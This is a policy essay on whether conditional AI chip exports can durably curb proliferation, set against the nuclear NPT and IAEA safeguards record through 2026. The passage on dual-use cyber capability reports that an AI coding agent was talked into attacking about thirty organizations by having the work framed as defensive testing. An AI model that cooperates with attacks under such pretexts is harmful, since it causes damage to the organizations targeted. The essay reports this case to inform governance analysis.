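# Whether controlled diffusion can durably govern the spread of dual-use AI

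## What controlled diffusion is and how to judge whether it lasts

By April 2024 G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), was selling its stakes in Chinese firms in exchange for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia's AI chips, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). Fast Company Middle East, citing the New York Times, reported that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its operations. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42, on condition that it meet security and reporting requirements, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

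In controlled diffusion, the holder of a powerful technology gives others access to it in return for security commitments, and refuses those who will not make them. A security commitment can be a promise to guard a data center, to screen customers, to admit inspectors or, as with G42, to drop a rival supplier. The aim is to slow proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, firms or individuals, while keeping the technology's civilian benefits. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export rules for AI. When BIS published a worldwide rule on AI exports in January 2025, Matthew Borman, then the acting head of export administration, described its aim as the "secure spread of AI capabilities".

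### Control, diffusion and leverage

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials to sort the other options Washington had into three strategies, which it calls control, diffusion and leverage.

A strategy of control keeps the most advanced chips, the largest computing clusters and the weights of the best models inside a small group of allies. (Weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever holds them can copy and run the model.) Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would certainly belong, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE would not. Supporters of control tend to expect dramatic gains in AI within a few years, so they see a data center in a half-friendly country as a liability. The host government could steal the weights or seize the building. Each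 new country at the frontier would also add a competitor with reasons to cut corners on safety.

Advocates of diffusion want to sell widely and fast, so that foreign customers build on American technology before Chinese firms reach them. Switching cloud providers is costly, which favors whoever arrives first. They also argue that controls encourage foreign competitors. They cite US limits on commercial satellite exports, which may have helped competing space industries grow, and Britain's controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British firms. Finally, they expect AI to spread slowly through economies, as electricity did. If it does, a short lead in the newest models matters little.

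Under a strategy of leverage, Washington allows sales country by country and sets conditions in return. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would limit those conditions to AI security, for instance protecting weights from theft, reporting incidents and keeping registries of chips. Others would also ask for UN votes, military basing or a break with Huawei. The G42 deal included conditions of both kinds. Despite its name, controlled diffusion is a form of leverage, not of the strategy that Winter-Levy calls diffusion.

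It is hard for Washington to decide what to demand in return for access. Asking too little gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions, but asking too much may lead the customer to turn to China. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft, G42's American partner, complained about the wait for licences even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei technology, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government was citing the delay as evidence of American unreliability.

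Much of the disagreement is about two forecasts: how soon AI will become decisive for national power, and how long the United States and its allies will remain the only large suppliers of the best chips. In December 2024 Winter-Levy judged that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs and so was unlikely to export many, but he warned that this might not last. Leverage depends more on the second forecast than control does. Control serves a purpose until a rival catches up, but customers can leave earlier, as soon as the rival offers a good enough product without conditions.

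### What there is to control

To build an advanced AI system, developers need AI chips (processors built for training and running large models) and data centers that house, power and cool thousands of them. They also need methods (algorithms, training data and the know-how to combine them) and skilled people. Training then produces the model's weights.

Chips and data centers are physical. A chip has to be shipped across a border, and an inspector can later check whether it is still where the buyer said it would be. The hardware is also concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced models. But a customer can rent data-center capacity over a network from another country, and so use chips without importing them.

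Weights and methods are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that transfers of algorithms, training data and models almost always happen electronically, so export authorities see far less of them than of goods passing through a port. Officials may need specialized audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Basic algorithms are mostly public already, and their uses are too general for most control lists to cover them. Engineers can't be copied as weights can, but they take methods with them to new employers, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect such moves to make controls largely ineffective over time.

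A supplier that regrets selling chips can withhold the next shipment, and the chips it has already delivered will become outdated, but it cannot recall a file of model weights after releasing it.

Outright refusal also has a drawback, because AI is dual-use and refusal blocks its civilian uses along with the harmful ones. In cyber security the two uses are nearly identical, since a model can find a software flaw equally well for someone who will repair it or someone who will exploit it. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine, that only attackers knew about, in time for it to be repaired. Four months later the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to target roughly thirty organizations. The group got the agent to cooperate by presenting the job as defensive testing, and the agent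 did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Woodward and Rogoyski infer from cases like these that defenders in a country cut off from the leading models fall behind attackers who have them. They concede that this risk lies mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions today result from basic security failings. The risk is still a reason to prefer conditional access to a flat refusal, at least for countries more likely to be targets than attackers.

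### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed item, or to pass it on, to a given recipient. The exporter first checks a control list, which describes items by technical specification. Under the American rules, whether a listed item needs a licence then depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Unlisted items can still need a licence under what SIPRI calls catch-all controls, for example when they are destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The government can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions that make security commitments legally binding. It can also waive the licence requirement for trusted recipients.

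American export rules still apply after goods leave the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers all items of US origin "wherever located", so a firm in one foreign country that resells an American chip to a buyer in another may need the US government's permission.

Goods made abroad can fall under the same American rules if they contain controlled American parts. Suppose a foreign manufacturer builds a machine worth $100,000 with $20,000 of these parts, which is a 20 percent share. The rules don't apply if the machine ships to most destinations, where the limit is 25 percent, but they do apply if it ships to one of a short list of the most restricted countries, where the limit is 10 percent. For some sensitive items, any American content is enough for the rules to apply.

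American jurisdiction can depend on how an item is made as well as what it contains. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend jurisdiction to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Much of the control over AI chips depends on this provision, because a foreign factory can make a chip that has no American parts but still relies on American design software or production equipment.

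The reach of the regulations has limits. They do not cover published information and software, which makes it hard to require a licence for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. BIS also has legal authority over resales but may not know when they happen, because two foreign firms can break an American rule without any American official hearing about it. This is usually called diversion, the passing of an exported item to a user or a use that the licence did not allow.

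In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Diffusion Framework, which made access to chips in most of the world depend on security conditions. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework and suspended enforcement. In July 2026 the UAE government and certain companies gained licence-free access to AI chips, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). In November 2026 BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips and formally rescinded the Framework, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

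### Four tests of durability

A controlled-diffusion arrangement can be worthwhile without being permanent. Some supporters think any delay justifies the effort, while critics ask what the delay is for. A sensible standard between these positions is that the arrangement should last as long as its members need to do something useful with the time, such as repairing vulnerable software. Whether it lasts that long depends on four things that an outsider can observe, at least in principle.

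| Test | Observation that counts as a pass | Observation that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Margin: excluded actors stay behind by a useful interval | The best system they can build, buy or steal trails the members' best by more than it would without controls, and members use the interval | They reach the dangerous capability at about the same time as members, or members let the interval go to waste |
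| Enforcement: breaches come to light and bring penalties | Inspectors find diverted items at a rate close to independent estimates, and offenders lose access | Outsiders uncover large breaches that inspectors missed, or known offenders keep their supply |
| Adaptation: rules change as fast as the technology | Regulators close a known gap, or drop an obsolete limit, before it undoes the margin | The gap stays open while excluded actors obtain through it what the rules deny them |
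| Membership: suppliers and recipients keep preferring to belong | Recipients renew their commitments when a rival offers a substitute, and suppliers support the rules | Recipients switch or build their own, or suppliers get the rules repealed |

Margin comes before the others because controlled diffusion exists to produce it, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In July 2026, the British and American government AI testing institutes measured the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, in an assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski summarize. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of result on 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. The gap was narrower in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models completed six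 or seven times in ten.

An attacker who can afford to retry may not care much whether an attack succeeds one time in ten or six times in ten. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that a full attempt at a different simulated attack, using a leading public model, cost about £65. The comparison is also limited because the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards and the exploit-writing score comes from a single benchmark. Even a large gap would not show that export controls caused it without an estimate of how the excluded developer would have performed with unrestricted access to chips.

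A year without reported breaches could mean that every recipient complied or that regulators failed to detect violations. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* promises that BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", but that is only a statement of intent. Evidence of enforcement would be the number of sites inspectors visited, how they chose them, and what happened to recipients that did not comply.

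The regulation of remote access is an example of a slow response. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity lay outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The rule that changed this for advanced chips came in November 2026, a little over four years after the first controls on chips for China. How serious a failure that was depends on how much computing Chinese companies rented in the meantime. But if a government rewrites its terms every year, recipients have a reason to doubt that the terms they are accepting will last.

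Suppliers and recipients have already helped to overturn a rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* described the May 2025 rescission as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Nvidia and AMD had argued that the limits could push customers toward China, and the European Commission had objected to second-tier status for some of its member states. Quiet acceptance is weaker evidence than protest, because a recipient with nowhere else to buy has not yet shown what it prefers. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, European governments paid for their own system, Galileo.

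## The nuclear bargain and its record

The exchange of nuclear technology for security commitments is about seventy years old, long enough to apply all four tests. It began after a policy of refusing to share the technology had failed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. In the same year Washington offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium supplies and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance and rejected it, according to one of the 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952, by which time American secrecy was protecting much less than it had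 in 1946.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency. According to the US Department of Energy (DOE) *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), nuclear nations would turn over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to the agency, which would share them with other countries for peaceful work such as agriculture. Cullen O'Keefe modelled his 2024 proposal for AI, "Chips for Peace", on the speech.

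The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit military use (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). It never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had in mind. Supplier governments preferred to sell directly, and the agency's main work became safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring used to check whether a recipient keeps its commitments.

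The United States sells nuclear technology under bilateral treaties called 123 agreements, after a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Since 1978, the law has required recipients without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. If they test a nuclear device, the United States can demand its equipment back. They also need American consent to re-export what they receive, and to carry out enrichment or reprocessing, which can both produce bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most power reactors or about 90 percent for a weapon. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country with a reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant has no bomb material in usable form. The UAE gave up both processes on its territory in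 its 2009 agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, extended a similar exchange to most of the world. Its text, published as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* by the UN's disarmament office, counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. The exchange is in four articles:

- Article II: states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them, and not to seek help in making them.
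- Article III: these states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Every member agrees to supply such states with nuclear material and specially designed equipment only under safeguards.
- Article IV: all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it undertake to do so.
- Article VI: all members undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

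Inspectors can check the promises in Articles II and III, but the treaty provides no inspector or deadline for Article VI, the nuclear powers' main obligation in return. Articles IV and X also leave a gap, because a member may legally build an enrichment plant under safeguards, accumulate material close to weapons grade, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

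### How inspectors detect a diversion

Nuclear safeguards begin with bookkeeping. The operator of a plant declares how much material it held at the start of a period, adds what it received or produced, subtracts what it shipped, and measures what remains. The gap between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

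Inspectors check the declared figures against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved material between visits. At a reactor they can count whole fuel assemblies, so the declared and measured amounts should match. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the two amounts almost never match exactly, because instruments are imprecise and residue collects in the pipes.

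The agency also needs to know how large a loss matters and how soon it must notice one. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency pairs that amount with a conversion time, the estimated time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

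| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

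The inspection goal for a plant combines a quantity goal and a timeliness goal. Under the quantity goal, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity of material over an accounting period, even in many small amounts. Under the timeliness goal, they must be able to rule out a sudden removal of that much, so they inspect more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, they inspect monthly.

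These goals leave some room for cheating, since a fully prepared state could shape stolen uranium metal in ten days, well within the monthly interval. At large plants, measurement error can also hide losses. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and bookkeeping alone could not reveal the loss of one. Inspectors at such plants have to rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks of smaller areas.

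The thresholds are disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from the chronically underfunded IAEA. This technical threshold has therefore stayed in place partly because tightening it would cost IAEA members more.

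The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 member states, and the board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto either measure.

### Breaches and repairs

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the agreements did not give inspectors the right to check, and Indian officials called the test a peaceful explosion. India had not joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid the test.

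Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1978 they had published common guidelines, which listed exports that would require safeguards and a promise from the buyer not to use them in any nuclear explosive. They also agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group included France, a major exporter that joined the NPT only in 1992. The response was fairly quick but incomplete, since a country could still import one safeguarded reactor while running another in secret. The suppliers did not agree to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material until 1992.

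By then Iraq had exposed a larger weakness. It was an NPT member, and its declared material passed routine inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, with some of the work at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. Ordinary inspectors had verified that Iraq's declarations were correct but had little means of finding out whether they were complete. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraqi officials had also planned to seize the safeguarded uranium in their research reactors' fuel and make a bomb quickly between inspections.

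The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 and adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and must admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, because an enrichment plant leaves traces that are hard to clean away. The protocol's weakness is that it is voluntary. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. By the agency's count, about 136 states had protocols in force around 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

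North Korea is the clearest case in which inspectors detected a violation but enforcement failed. It joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. Their samples soon indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

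That deal collapsed after Washington accused North Korea in 2002 of a secret enrichment effort. North Korea again announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea has kept its weapons. Members never removed the right to withdraw under Article X or settled whether North Korea had used it lawfully. One summary of the treaty's status, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), counts 188 parties, excluding North Korea.

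A. Q. Khan's network showed that a recipient can become a supplier. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops in several countries and a trading hub in Dubai. The buyers did not need approval from any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

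Western intelligence services penetrated Khan's network, and in October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to maintain export controls and to outlaw such trade by private actors. The resolution came nearly thirty years after Khan left the Netherlands. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and Pakistan, then an American ally in the war in Afghanistan, escaped serious punishment.

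In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, place the civilian ones under inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Defenders said the exemption put more reactors under safeguards and acknowledged India's careful record on exports. Critics replied that India was getting the nuclear trade that other countries had given up the bomb to obtain, and that imported fuel would free its domestic uranium for weapons. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, justifying them as an extension of an older contract.

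The exemption also shows how narrow a favorable inspection result can be. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use in 2024. All three countries have nuclear weapons, but the conclusion does not cover their military plants, which are outside their safeguards agreements.

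### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear nations. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a SIPRI figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

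Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which made six devices and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Israel probably had its first weapon by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea acquired theirs afterwards, and of these four, only North Korea had joined the treaty beforehand. Several other members tried to acquire nuclear weapons, including Iraq and Libya.

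Most excluded states have stayed behind for more than half a century, which is a strong record on the test of margin but much weaker evidence that the bargain was the cause. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban when he warned that nuclear weapons could spread, and nobody can observe how many countries would have built them without the treaty. Governments with no interest in the bomb also gave up little by signing. If they make up most of the membership, the record would be good even if the treaty had no effect.

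### Whether civilian assistance spreads weapons

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has argued that the bargain partly defeats its own purpose. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. The relationship held even for help that suppliers consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. He argues that civilian help makes a later bomb cheaper and leaves the country with people who know how to work with nuclear material, so leaders who come to face a threat see a weapon as achievable.

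Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers only sensitive assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. France gave Israel such help, and China gave it to Pakistan. Kroenig found that recipients were much more likely to acquire weapons, but he did not find the same danger in ordinary civilian aid. He repeated this argument in a 2010 exchange of letters with Fuhrmann and other critics in *International Security*.

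If Kroenig is right, a supplier can share reactors safely as long as it withholds a few dangerous technologies. But almost any sharing adds to the risk if Fuhrmann is right, and the supplier has to decide whether the commitments it gets in return outweigh that risk. India fits Fuhrmann's account better, because it received a reactor and training from abroad and then built its own plant to extract the plutonium.

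Fuhrmann's result is uncertain for several reasons. A signed agreement may lead to few deliveries or none. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that wants to keep a weapons option open has a reason to seek reactors. Above all, only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so recoding a few disputed cases can change the result. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan made this criticism of the whole field in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009). In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested the variables that earlier studies had favored and found that most did little to predict cases outside the data used to fit the models.

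In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found, contrary to Fuhrmann, that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to pursue or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also attract foreign scrutiny, which makes a parallel weapons effort easier to notice. He adds that they give the country a fuel supply and foreign partners that it could lose by pursuing weapons.

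On the other side, *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that states receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. Such aid is closer to Kroenig's sensitive category than to help with a hospital's isotope laboratory. The studies come closest to agreement on the danger of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but whether an ordinary reactor adds to the danger remains unsettled.

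### What else held states back

Miller's earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting weapons programmes. They have rarely stopped a programme that was already under way. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to states seeking the bomb. Leaders whose countries depended on the United States for trade or protection then had good reason not to start. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, so sanctions were imposed mainly on the states hardest to influence, which makes them look less effective than they are. In data for 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states more dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue weapons once the threat was credible.

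Several of these causes worked together in South Korea. In the mid-1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France while it pursued a secret weapons programme. American officials threatened both the alliance and the financing of a South Korean power reactor, and Seoul gave up the French plant. The civilian bargain supplied part of the leverage, because South Korea wanted the reactor. But the United States also had tens of thousands of troops defending South Korea, a source of leverage that few reactor suppliers have.

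In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a formal model and historical evidence to treat the regime as collusion between Washington and Moscow, in which each held back its own allies and clients on the understanding that the other would do the same. An episode from 1977 fits this theory well, when Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert and the two governments pressed South Africa to stop. In a work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues make the related argument that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and found a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

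Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives more credit to American persistence. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) traces how US officials spent decades persuading governments to join the NPT and its later additions. American power let them use methods ranging from diplomatic appeals to inducements and pressure. Her account implies that the regime will weaken as American influence declines unless another power takes over this role, and she sees little sign of China doing so.

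These explanations overlap, but they differ on what would make the bargain fail. Miller's account implies that countries that depend on the United States should stay restrained even if Washington and Moscow quarrel. Coe and Vaynman would expect trouble as soon as the major powers stop cooperating, especially with countries that one of those powers wants to protect.

Alliances also reduced the demand for weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, but American security guarantees made one less necessary. Military force has a more doubtful record. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin the determined secret programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later.

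The scarcity of fissile material made proliferation easier to control, and would have slowed it even without a treaty. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes years and large, specialized plants that intelligence agencies have a chance of finding. How far AI chips share these properties is a separate question.

The bargain therefore explains only part of the gap between the 25 nuclear states once forecast and the nine that exist, but it still mattered. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992, before the country had tested a weapon. Civilian trade gave suppliers something to withhold. The treaty also gave governments an agreed definition of a violation, which made it easier for rivals to vote together against a violator.

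### The treaty in 2026

The 2026 NPT Review Conference tested how much of that agreement remains. Members meet roughly every five years and adopt a final document by consensus. On 22 May, after four weeks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward. An important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats told the association that the American delegation had insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

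Negotiators had already removed much else. Geo News reported that the last draft did not mention North Korea's programme and no longer called on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026. Dropping that call bears directly on Article VI, because the two countries hold about 90 percent of the world's warheads. States that gave up the bomb in return for a promise of disarmament now have less in return than they did a year earlier.

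The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without a final document, and members last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy (RIA Novosti, *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО*, 2026). Goodman writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue: a weapons-free zone in the Middle East in 2015, a Ukrainian power plant under Russian occupation in 2022, and Iran in 2026.

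The lack of an agreed document changes no member's legal obligations. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and earlier conferences, including those of 1990 and 2005, also ended without agreement. Since 2010, however, members have lost the ability to agree on new steps, so the failures are better evidence of difficulty adapting the treaty than of weakening membership.

Iran's case is more serious because it concerns enforcement. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear facilities, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt certain activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and withdrew that relief by restoring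 its sanctions, although Iran was still complying. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA reports confirmed Iran's initial compliance, and that Iran reduced its compliance as the American sanctions grew.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to many of the undamaged facilities, as the IAEA (2025) reported that November, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026.

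The board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can both veto Council action, voted against. The Arms Control Association therefore considers a response from the Council unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this contrast with 2006, because inspectors still report violations but the major powers no longer agree on how to respond.

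The uncertainty about Iran's material is large. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which inspectors are supposed to verify every month, according to The Insider's summary of an Associated Press report (2026). That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 13 November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This is not evidence that Iran is building a weapon, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October that his staff had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

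Iranian officials blame the attacks for the gap in the agency's knowledge. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reported that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the board his country would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its materials and sites. He said IAEA bodies had issued nearly ten condemnations of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq but had been silent this time. The complaint leaves out the finding of non-compliance that preceded the attacks, and few civilian uses require uranium enriched to 60 percent. But other governments may take the complaint seriously, because a state that declares its sites to inspectors also reveals their locations to potential attackers.

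Iran remains a member of the NPT. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, and a withdrawal bill has been before parliament since late March, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026). On 1 November the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had repeated that Iran belonged to the treaty and upheld its commitments.

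Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, an Iranian legislator on the national security committee, has argued against leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He warned that withdrawal could suggest a move toward weapons and allow other countries to act against Iran. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) includes his warning in a survey of the debate. Khatiri writes for the Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to the Iranian government, and he sees support for withdrawal spreading well beyond the hardliners. Bakhshayesh's argument depends on withdrawal still being risky for Iran. That risk has so far helped to keep Iran in the treaty, though it has not been enough to get inspectors back into the bombed sites.

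## Choosing a component and a threshold that can hold

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, the parts of a weapon that are hardest to make. A government that wants to control AI has to pick a component in the same way and set a threshold, the level of performance above which that component needs a licence. Both choices have to remain effective through years of technical change.

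### What makes a component controllable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and people that AI also depends on: suppliers can withhold it, outsiders can detect it, officials can count it, and only a few firms can make it.

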